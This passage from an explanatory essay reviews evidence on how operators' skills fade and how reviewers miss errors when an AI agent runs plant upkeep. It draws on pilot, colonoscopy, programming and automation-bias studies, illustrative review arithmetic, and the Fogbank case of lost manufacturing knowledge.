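An average also combines skills that fade at different rates. Holding the main at 5 bar with a valve is a hand skill. Working out whether a worn impeller or a bad sensor has made the pump speed up is a diagnostic one. Starting the pump manually takes procedural memory: the operator has to recall the steps, do them in order and keep track of how far along they are. (Tatel uses "procedural" differently, for any learned skill that involves movement.)

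Arthur and colleagues found a larger loss for mental tasks (d = −1.15) than for physical ones (−0.75). Pilots show a similar difference. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

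Airline pilots keep flying, but with much of the work automated. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with various automatic systems switched off, while the researchers counted significant errors in course, speed and altitude.

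The 16 pilots flew mostly well by hand. During the arrival, for example, without the autopilot or its guidance display, they missed 15% of their speed targets and 2% of their courses. They did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot completed all three phases without a navigation error. Nearly all could still operate the old radio-navigation equipment. They made the serious errors because they failed to check the chart, establish where the aircraft was and work out what should happen next.

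The researchers also made instruments fail after disabling the system that would normally have warned the pilots. In one failure, which closely resembles the drifting pressure sensor, one altimeter gave a false reading while the others remained correct. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked another altimeter. Twelve followed the false reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who did not visibly check. At the water works, the equivalent mistake would be to notice that the pump was running fast but never walk to the pipe to read the mechanical gauge.

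In a harder test, every airspeed reading was wrong. Fifteen pilots slowed enough to trigger the stall warning, and half of the pilots triggered it at least four times.

The study can't show that automation caused these weaknesses, because nobody had tested the same pilots earlier and there was no comparison group who flew without automation. Eleven of the pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none practised navigating without the flight computer. Their navigation may have been worse because that skill fades faster, because they never practised it, or both. The 1971 experiment separates these explanations better, since its pilots stopped practising everything at once.

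The result about diagnosis is probably the most relevant to plant operators. When a process is slow and its local loops are automatic, operators rarely need fast manual control, but they do need to explain every unfamiliar fault. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong but had trouble working out what to do next. An operator whose agent normally supplies the diagnosis might respond to an alarm just as promptly and then struggle in the same way.

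### Doctors after AI arrived

Colonoscopy offers more direct evidence about AI. A doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the video and marks suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, when they used the software in only some examinations, they found adenomas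 in 22.4% of the 648 done without it. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The study's result may reflect a change in the patients rather than in the doctors. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) considers differences between the two groups of patients a major concern. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and it is unclear whether they had randomly assigned everyone in the later group to an examination without AI. They also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find, and there were too few examinations to follow each doctor separately. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation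 or a longer trend could also have contributed.

The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. The fall also remained after the researchers adjusted for several known differences. But The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives a detection rate of 25.3% for examinations done with AI, below the 28.4% at the same centres before they had it. In Zhou's summary of 44 randomised trials, AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. Either the Polish endoscopists' skills declined enough to outweigh this benefit, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

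The researchers were surprised that detection fell most at the centres with the highest initial rates, The Hospitalist reported. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. The larger drop could also be regression to the mean, since a centre that has an unusually good three months will usually do less well in the next three, with or without AI.

Later studies have not found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. This is closer to what happens when a plant loses its agent. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages cannot be compared directly with the Polish ones.

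| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, in an analysis that accounted for differences between individual doctors. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. They had also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually.

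*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre in Japan for three years. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline over time. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed kept that skill.

The Polish result remains a warning, but later studies have not confirmed it. Three months also seems a short time to forget a skill that the doctors had practised for an average of 28 years. If the decline was real, a change of habit is a more plausible cause than forgetting. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people watching recorded colonoscopies moved their eyes less across the screen when the software was on.

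The reassuring results from Norway and Japan may not apply to plants. The Japanese centre kept half of its rooms free of AI, so its doctors still routinely worked unaided. Even with the software on, a doctor steers the instrument and inspects the bowel, whereas an agent that clears a fault before anyone has looked at it removes the operator's whole task. A plant would be more comparable to the Japanese centre if its operators still cleared half of the faults themselves. In the illustrative figures, those operators would still get one intervention a year.

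### Learning the job with AI from the start

Recruits who join a plant after an agent has taken over the upkeep have no old skills to lose, but they may be unable to learn the job at all. Bainbridge raised this concern about later generations of operators.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the group that worked by hand, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance.

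How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Participants who asked it to explain things, or who checked their own understanding, did much better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main one because participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

Because the researchers assigned access to the AI at random, the study gives better evidence of cause than either the Polish or the pilot study. It also concerns a language model and tests a skill close to diagnosis. But it covered only one session of about an hour, with a quiz straight afterwards. A recruit at a water works learns over years, often beside a colleague, and has to deal with noise, smells and corroded valves as well as text. The study suggests that letting an agent do a newcomer's first hundred diagnoses would be a poor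 way to prepare them to do the next one alone. It doesn't show how large the deficit would be after five years on the job.

The Norwegian trial was more encouraging: its less experienced doctors also worked with AI early in their careers, but they were no worse without it afterwards. They had kept doing the examination themselves while the AI pointed things out, whereas the programmers who scored lowest had handed the task over to the AI. The staff at Yokkaichi who learned from watching the AI could compare what it did with their own experience of running the column, which a recruit would not have.

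### The missing study of operators

None of these studies followed plant operators who work with an agent. In the neighbouring field of computer networks, language-model agents already help staff diagnose faults and plan configuration changes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys that field. Its evidence base contains 185 records, and its main search ran to the end of May 2026, with an update in August. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and help with diagnosis, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act on their own. It covers human factors under one of its six headings, but its main question is whether safeguards keep pace with the authority given to agents, rather than how staff skills change over the years.

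The survey separates evidence transferred from other fields, including research on people and automation, from tests of actual network agents. The same caution applies to plants. Studies of pilots and doctors give good reason to expect some loss of skill, particularly in diagnosis, but they don't establish the rate of loss at a water works.

A utility could collect some of the missing evidence itself. It could time each operator on a few standard faults, without help, before the agent starts work, and repeat the test every year. Running the same tests at a similar site without an agent would show whether any decline came from the agent or from something else, such as retirements. A utility that begins testing five years after installing an agent will not know how skilled its operators were before, just as Casner and colleagues could not say how well their pilots had once navigated.

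### Refresher practice and its evidence

Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that was "laughable" at a plant, the owner would have to provide practice on a simulator. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but only a realistic one can teach fast, accurate reactions. For faults that appear as changes over time, such as a slowly drifting sensor, trainees need a simulator that runs in time, because a picture of the control panel won't show the trend.

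Some experimental evidence from process control supports practising hands-on control. Kluge and Frank (2014), in *Counteracting skill decay*, taught people to start up a simulated waste-water plant and compared several kinds of refresher before a later test. People who practised the start-up again retained it better than people who had no refresher. The participants were newly trained and were tested within weeks, so the experiment supports refreshers for recent recruits more directly than for veterans who last ran the plant by hand years ago.

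Tatel's analysis covers longer gaps. In some of its studies, people had occasional chances to use the skill, such as an earlier test, access to a simulator or a hospital rotation. Accuracy in those studies fell by about 0.02 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.08 in the others. The estimates below follow from the coefficients Tatel reports.

| Time since training | No reported use | Occasional use |
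|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| 12 months | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| 24 months | −2.1 | −1.3 |

At six months, the people with occasional practice appear to be worse off, but practice is unlikely to be the cause. The two columns come from different studies of different tasks, and people seem to forget the tasks in the second column quickly at first. The benefit for accuracy appears only after about ten months. There was no benefit for speed, and the benefit for measures that combined speed and accuracy was similar in size but not statistically significant. Occasional practice therefore probably slows the loss of accuracy over long gaps, but we can't tell from these figures how much practice a plant operator needs.

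People in aviation have turned their evidence into rules of thumb. Mengelkoch and colleagues recommended that pilots learn hand skills well and then practise them occasionally, but practise mental skills more often, however well they first learned them. Casner and colleagues see the same distinction in US rules, under which a pilot can still fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but loses the right to fly by instruments after six months. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote manual flying when conditions are suitable.

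Retaining a skill depends on what pilots practise as well as how often. Many practise by switching off the autopilot but leaving on the flight director, a display that shows them which way to steer. Casner and colleagues concluded that this probably doesn't maintain their instrument-reading skills, because the computer still determines what to do. Similarly, a plant operator who carries out an agent's repair plan by hand stays familiar with the valves but doesn't practise diagnosing faults.

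Practising a fixed list of faults may not prepare operators for unfamiliar ones. In the simulated failures, pilots who said their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than those who said it didn't. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had already argued that because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training should teach general strategies, using faults that the trainer knows but the trainee doesn't.

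An agent could make such training easier to arrange. Each fault it resolves leaves a record of the readings, the alarm and, once somebody has confirmed it, the cause. A supervisor could give an operator the readings from last month's faults without the agent's diagnosis, ask for an explanation and a next step, then compare the answers with the record. For the drifting sensor, the right next step would be to get a second measurement of the pressure. The exercise poses no risk to the plant and needs no special equipment, but no study has yet tested it with plant staff.

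The time required is modest. To restore two interventions per operator per year, the illustrative plant would add 38 practice sessions to the two real events that remain. At two hours each, the sessions would take 76 hours a year, or just under four hours per operator. The utility could save time by training only five of the 20 operators, one for each crew on a five-crew rota. But then each shift would depend on one person, and the plant would again lose knowledge when somebody falls ill or retires.

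Practice on the live process can be expensive. By Yokogawa's figures, running the column at Yokkaichi by hand takes about two-thirds more steam than leaving it to the controller. A mistake could also spoil the product. For a column like that one, it makes sense to do most of the practice on a simulator, perhaps the one engineers used to train the controller. At a small water works with a spare pump and a full reservoir, an operator could hold the pressure by hand for half an hour at little cost, with a colleague watching and the pressure switch still connected.

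Refreshers of this kind maintain one person's ability to do one task. Testing whether a whole shift can run the plant with the agent disabled takes a larger drill. The refreshers also have to continue for as long as the agent works well, which is when they are easiest to cancel. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

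## Why people who supervise a reliable agent miss its errors

An operator who has kept all the old skills can still approve an agent's mistake. Plans for AI in control rooms often rely on a person to catch such mistakes. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from a US national laboratory, lists invented output among the risks and calls human oversight crucial.

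Psychologists were studying how well people supervise automation long before language models existed, and they describe three problems. Complacency is checking less because the system is usually right. Automation bias is following the system's advice despite contrary evidence. The out-of-the-loop problem is not knowing the state of the infrastructure when asked to step in.

Suppose the agent at the waterworks notices the pump speeding up, concludes that a main has burst and proposes closing a valve. A complacent operator approves without checking the flow trend. An operator with automation bias checks the trend, sees that flow is normal, which doesn't fit a burst, and approves anyway. If the agent then crashes, an operator who is out of the loop doesn't know which valves it has closed.

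*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and found that people become complacent when their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Drivers who supervise a partly automated car have a similar job, and *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier evidence on them as mixed. Only some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on.

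### An aid that was wrong once

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied a task similar to plant upkeep. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system, which normally controlled its own oxygen, pressure and temperature. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, the students had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. They also had two side tasks.

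After a first round without help, 42 students got a software aid and the other 14 continued without one. For one group, the aid only diagnosed each fault. For another, it also listed the actions to take, and for the last, it carried out those actions once the student approved. The researchers warned the students that the aid could make mistakes and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then got the next one wrong.

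Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid accepted its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one identified the fault correctly. The aid's level of authority made no significant difference. Six of the 14 students who received only a diagnosis accepted the wrong one, as did seven of the 14 who also received advice and five of the 14 who approved the aid's actions. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the result gives no reason to think advisory mode protects against this kind of mistake.

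Complacency explains fewer than half of these errors, because 11 of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, and those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

In a follow-up experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after each student's decision and asked what the student had seen. Eleven had accepted a wrong diagnosis, six of them without checking everything. Of the five who had checked everything, four could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three remembered seeing a normal nitrogen flow when the flow on the screen had been much lower. A normal flow would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. One student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway. A log entry that a reviewer opened the flow trend is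 therefore weak evidence that the reviewer took it in.

The aid still helped overall. Students with the aid correctly diagnosed nearly all of the other faults, compared with about 91% for those working alone. Even counting the wrong diagnosis, the aided students got about 98% of the 19 faults right. On these figures, the aid would have had to be wrong about one time in five before students did better without it. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that people wouldn't check more carefully if the aid failed that often.

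The share of people who accept a wrong diagnosis also varies widely. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies of the same kind of task, in which 21% and 75% of participants accepted one. They also describe a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. Both aids improved pilots' decisions when the aids were right, but when the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel that the aircraft's behaviour didn't match the diagnosis. The aid that recommended a response did more harm than the one that only located the ice.

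### Taking over in an unknown state

To step in, an operator needs what psychologists call situation awareness, which means knowing the current readings, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) describes a study of people who made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, an older kind of AI program. When the system failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers. According to Manzey and colleagues, the group that slowed down most had used a system that acted with its user's consent, much like an agent that acts on approval.

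In 2014, Onnasch led a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that varied how much a system did for its users. For each experiment, the team ranked the versions of the system from least to most automated and measured how closely that order matched the order of people's results. A score of +1 means that more automation always went with better results, and −1 means that it always went with worse ones. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare the meta-analysis's result to felling trees, where the tallest fall hardest.

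| What the experiments measured | Average score | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work with the automation running | +0.51 | 16 |
| The same work after the automation broke down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

The trade-off was steepest between systems that only analyse information and systems that also choose an action. For the town's pump, the first would report a probable sensor fault and the second would recommend a new setpoint. Experiments comparing the two kinds of system gave scores of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Those scores come from at most six experiments and show only the direction of an effect, not its size. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students.

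Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same prediction on expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure-relief equipment with the help of a computerised procedure system, which was automated to different degrees. More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with a valve that failed to close, and their situation awareness improved on the researchers' measure.

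Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment did not test what happens when the automation itself is wrong, because the valve failed but the procedure system never did. They add that the awareness measure covered which readings were important rather than what the readings were, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to show a difference. The operators' own ratings did point to more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

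Both results could be true of the same plant. A reliable agent could help a crew deal with a stuck valve and still leave them less able to notice when the agent has misdiagnosed one. Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that complex plants differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody can deduce from laboratory data how operators of complex plants will perform. If they are right, a utility would learn more from testing its own crews, and the tests should include faults in the agent as well as in the plant.

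*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test how electricity grid operators use an AI tool that recommends what to do if a line or generator fails. The researchers record how long the operator takes, how many changes they make to the grid and how far any equipment remains outside its limits. A chest sensor tracks variation in the operator's heartbeat as a sign of mental effort, and a questionnaire measures trust. The researchers tried the method on one person, which is enough to find problems with the tool but not to estimate how often operators follow bad advice.

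### What reviewing every proposal achieves

The following figures are illustrative. An agent makes 500 proposals a day, about as many as the outage requests that California's agents screen, and a person must approve each one. At one minute each, reviewing them takes 8.3 hours, a full shift without a break. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the agent makes about 183 wrong proposals a year. Reviewers who catch 70% of them let about 55 through:

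wrong actions per year = proposals per day × 365 × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The 70% is an assumption, but it lies between two laboratory results. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 57% of the students using a diagnostic aid noticed when its diagnosis was wrong. In the follow-up, 80% of those who had not previously seen the aid fail noticed the error. None of those students had to review hundreds of proposals a day for months.

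The reviewers in this example catch one error about every three days, or one per 24 hours of reviewing. If they also wrongly reject just 1% of good proposals, they reject five a day, or 14 for every real error they catch. Most of their objections are therefore mistaken, and each one delays a job or starts an argument. After a few months, a sensible person will probably become complacent and object less often, partly because they have correctly learned that their objections are usually wrong.

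A more reliable agent makes complacency more likely but can still be a clear improvement.

| Agent's error rate | Share reviewers catch | Wrong proposals a year | Wrong actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 70% | 183 | 55 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 183 | 110 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 18 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 18 | 16 |

Even if reviewers approved everything, the better agent would cause only 18 wrong actions a year, a third as many as the weaker agent would cause with fairly careful reviewers. But in the bottom row, a person spends every shift reviewing proposals to prevent about two wrong actions a year, and that time would be better spent on something else.

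These totals also count every wrong action equally. Ordering the wrong bearing wastes some money, but leaving the PLC on the old scaling after fitting the new pressure sensor would raise the pressure in the town's main far above its setpoint.

### Getting more out of human approval

One remedy is to show reviewers the agent's evidence, as the California system does. According to slides from NASA, this kind of transparency can help people respond better to automation failures while keeping the benefits of automation. The students' results suggest that this remedy has limits. The students could open the evidence with one click, and 11 of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at all of it.

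The agent also chooses its own citations, so it can quote the manual on burst mains accurately even when no main has burst. A more useful screen would show the readings that distinguish one explanation from another, such as the flow when the agent suspects a burst main. The software could also require the reviewer to type in the flow before approving. That would help with reviewers who look at a reading without taking it in, but Manzey and colleagues did not test it.

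The aided students checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. When two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, they looked at 97.6% of the information they needed. When they also had to operate something and watch the response, the figure fell to 91.1%. Students whose aid acted once they approved were the most likely to skip this extra step.

At the water works, the extra step is walking to the pipe to read the mechanical gauge, because the trend on the reviewer's screen comes from the faulty sensor. A utility could require a gauge reading on the work order before the agent's repair goes ahead. The experiments show that people tend to skip such steps, but not how many errors a compulsory check would catch.

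Seeded errors, mistakes that a supervisor deliberately adds to the reviewer's queue, have better experimental support. In the follow-up experiment, half of the students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it made another at the end, two of those 44 students accepted it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail (20.4%). The students who saw the early error slowly regained their trust in the aid over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking more thoroughly than the others. The researchers had warned both groups that the aid could be wrong, so seeing it fail had an effect that the warning alone did not.

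If the example plant improved by the same proportion, its 55 wrong actions a year would fall to about 12. This estimate is optimistic, because the comparison is based on 11 mistakes by students, and the longest sessions lasted about two hours. An operator may need a reminder every week, or may learn to recognise the fakes.

Seeded errors would also let the utility measure its catch rate, which it otherwise can't know because nobody counts the errors that everyone missed. Adding one a day would triple the number of errors reviewers see, from one every two days to three every two days. After 100 seeded errors, the utility would know its catch rate to within about nine percentage points, at least for the kinds of error the supervisor thought to include. The software must block every seeded proposal even if the reviewer approves it.

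Checking a random sample of proposals prevents very few wrong actions, but it does measure the agent's error rate. Suppose an engineer picks 25 of the day's 500 proposals at random and spends ten minutes on each, or just over four hours in total. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the engineer will find an error only about once every 40 days, even without missing any in the sample. If a software update made errors ten times as common, the engineer would start to find one about every four days, and somebody could investigate within a few weeks. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one proposal in 1,000 is wrong would take about 3,000 checks without finding an error, or four months at this pace.

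The owner could instead reserve human approval for consequential actions. Suppose 20 of the 500 proposals are consequential, and that a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each catches 95% of the errors among them. The other 480 go ahead without review. If errors are equally common in both groups, the results are:

| | Approve all 500 | Approve only the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per day | 8.3 hours | 5 hours |
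| Wrong consequential actions a year | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Wrong minor actions a year | 53 | 175 |

The plant gets far fewer serious errors but more than three times as many minor ones. This is worthwhile only if the minor errors are easy to undo and the plant's fixed limits and interlocks contain them. The 95% figure is a guess, and none of the experiments described here tested this arrangement.

People should also decide in advance which actions count as consequential, because an agent that misunderstands a fault may misjudge the importance of its own repair. The rules should depend on what an action could do rather than how large it looks. Changing the sensor's scaling means editing a few numbers in the PLC, but it counts as consequential because it affects both the pressure in the main and the reading on the operator's screen. So does any change to an alarm or protective limit, and any change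 the agent makes at many sites at once.

An approval button can encourage haste. Students whose aid acted on approval ordered the correct repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the other aided groups, although all the groups received the same diagnoses. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues describe, the most automated aid acted after a fixed interval unless the user vetoed it. Its users checked the diagnoses more carefully than people who had to carry out the aid's advice themselves, and they coped better when the aid failed completely. They couldn't speed up the repair by agreeing early, which may be why they spent the time checking. For changes that aren't urgent, a utility could get some of the same benefit by disabling the approval button for the first few minutes.

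Requiring operators to approve only some changes reduces their situation awareness, because they no longer see most of what the agent does. If the agent stops working mid-shift, they may know about the 20 changes they reviewed but nothing about the other 480. It would help to give operators a short summary of the pumps, valves and setpoints the agent has changed, and to have them make some of the routine changes themselves.

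## Plant knowledge that was never written down

Operators who take over from an agent also need knowledge that no summary or manual contains. For example, a waterworks may have a valve that sticks in cold weather. The manufacturer's manual doesn't mention this, because the valve worked well when it was new. The technicians know to stop when it resists, back off a quarter turn and try again. If they all retire without telling anyone, the next person to close the valve in the cold may force it and break the stem.

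Tacit knowledge is what skilled people know how to do but have not written down or cannot write down. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Collins (2010) argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* that the term covers three kinds of knowledge, which he called relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if somebody made the effort. The trick with the cold valve, for example, could be written down in one sentence. Perhaps nobody did so because everyone on the shift already knew it, or because the work-order form had no space for it. Some people also keep such knowledge to themselves because it makes them harder to replace.

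Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people have but can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. A technician closing a large valve by hand can feel through the wheel whether it has shut properly or caught on grit. Instruments can make some of this knowledge explicit. A torque sensor on the stem might record the difference, but studying its readings wouldn't teach a recruit to feel it.

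Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, as the rules of a language do. When a particular operator radios that a pump sounds "a bit rough", the rest of the crew know whether it can wait or needs an immediate response. Nobody set this convention, and it changes as people join and leave, so an interview with any one of them would capture only part of it.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins called relational tacit knowledge the key to telling the three kinds apart. This kind also matters most to a utility with little time, because a notebook or an agent can preserve it.

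### Learning beside someone who knows

People pass on much of this knowledge while they deal with faults together. Suppose a recruit goes with a technician to check the drifting pressure sensor and learns things that a classroom course would probably not have covered. They walk past the cold-weather valve, and the technician mentions it because frost is forecast. At the pipe, the recruit closes another valve while the technician keeps a hand on the wheel and says when to stop. The recruit also hears how the crew talks to the control room.

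In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that written instructions are a poor substitute for teaching in person or practice. They point out that nobody teaches a child to ride a bicycle from a long list of instructions, and that people who know science well from books will fail at first if they try a delicate experiment from written instructions alone. Even an experienced scientist sometimes needs face-to-face teaching or a long period of trial and error.

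An agent can interrupt this teaching without anyone intending it. If the agent diagnoses the fault and writes the work order, one technician can go out with the right part, and the recruit has no reason to come along. Routine jobs also help pay for a recruit's training. Once an agent does them, a junior post brings in little money until the recruit is skilled, so a manager with a tight budget may leave it empty. This is a prediction based on how the work is organised, not a measured trend.

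The following illustrative figures give an idea of how much a recruit could miss. A plant has 30 quirks like the sticking valve, and each one matters in a fault once every two years on average. A recruit works beside a veteran for four years, until the veteran retires, and they attend every fault that the agent leaves to people. If faults occur at random, the recruit's chance of meeting a particular quirk at least once is

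chance = 1 − e^(−n)

where n is the average number of times the quirk comes up while they work together.

| Share of faults the agent handles | Average times each quirk comes up (n) | Chance of learning it | Quirks learned, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 86% | 26 |
| 50% | 1 | 63% | 19 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 33% | 10 |
| 95% | 0.1 | 10% | 3 |

If the agent handles 80% of faults, the recruit would need to work beside the veteran for 20 years to learn 26 quirks. Practice can restore a faded skill, but after the veteran leaves, nobody can explain the other 20 quirks.

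The example is too pessimistic in two ways. It leaves out what people tell each other over lunch, and it assumes that the two workers never visit a fault the agent has diagnosed. Somebody still has to fit the part, and a utility could send them both. The agent also frees some of the veteran's time, which the utility could use for teaching if a manager schedules it.

### Fogbank, a material that proved hard to make again

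The US nuclear weapons programme is a well-documented example of what it can cost to recover lost knowledge. Fogbank is the code name for a secret material in some American warheads, including the W76, which the Navy carries on submarines. The government made Fogbank at its Y-12 plant in Tennessee in the 1980s, then decided in the early 1990s to stop making it and dismantle the production facility. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank.

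According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, NNSA had kept few records of the process for making Fogbank. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. The only old production facility that remained was a pilot plant, which could make small quantities for tests.

NNSA recognised the risk at the start. It planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to experiment at the pilot plant in the meantime, and to consider an easier substitute.

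The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. Its schedule had no slack, NNSA and the contractor disagreed about the safety rules, and the manager responsible for the warhead had no authority over the construction. The plant was also the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, so the site had little recent experience building one.

NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests and partly because NNSA was confident it could make Fogbank again. In a review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned that it is often a mistake to assume "we did it before so we can do it again". Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other weapons. After it resumed in 2004, staff discovered that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product,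 but they did less of this work than planned.

In March 2007, NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

| What NNSA paid for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing a substitute after all | $23 million |
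| Keeping the assembly plant in Texas on standby | $24 million |

The standby cost included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble. Some accounts give a total of $92 million, but that figure appears to include the cost of the substitute twice.

The technical cause was an impurity, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new plant made purer Fogbank than the old one had, but the material needed the impurity to work properly. The original purification step had always left some of the impurity behind, and nobody had documented, tested or controlled it. Once engineers understood what the impurity did, they changed the process to put it back.

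Better interviews with the original staff might not have helped, since they apparently didn't know that the impurity mattered. Old plants can also depend on accidents like this. In the earlier example of the town's pump, the new pressure sensor responded faster than the old one, and the pump began to hunt. The old sensor's slowness had helped keep the pressure steady, though nobody had designed it to.

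NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints answers in which the agency attributed its difficulties to rebuilding a complex process from scratch. The agency conceded that retirements had made the job harder, but said that it had solved all the problems and that the new material was at least as good as the old. A writer at the Center argued that GAO's findings were evidence of terrible management rather than a lack of expertise.

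Bad management and lost knowledge could both have contributed to the delay. NNSA needed two years for relearning because the old staff and plant were gone, and late construction left it only one. GAO observed that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the programme's overall delay.

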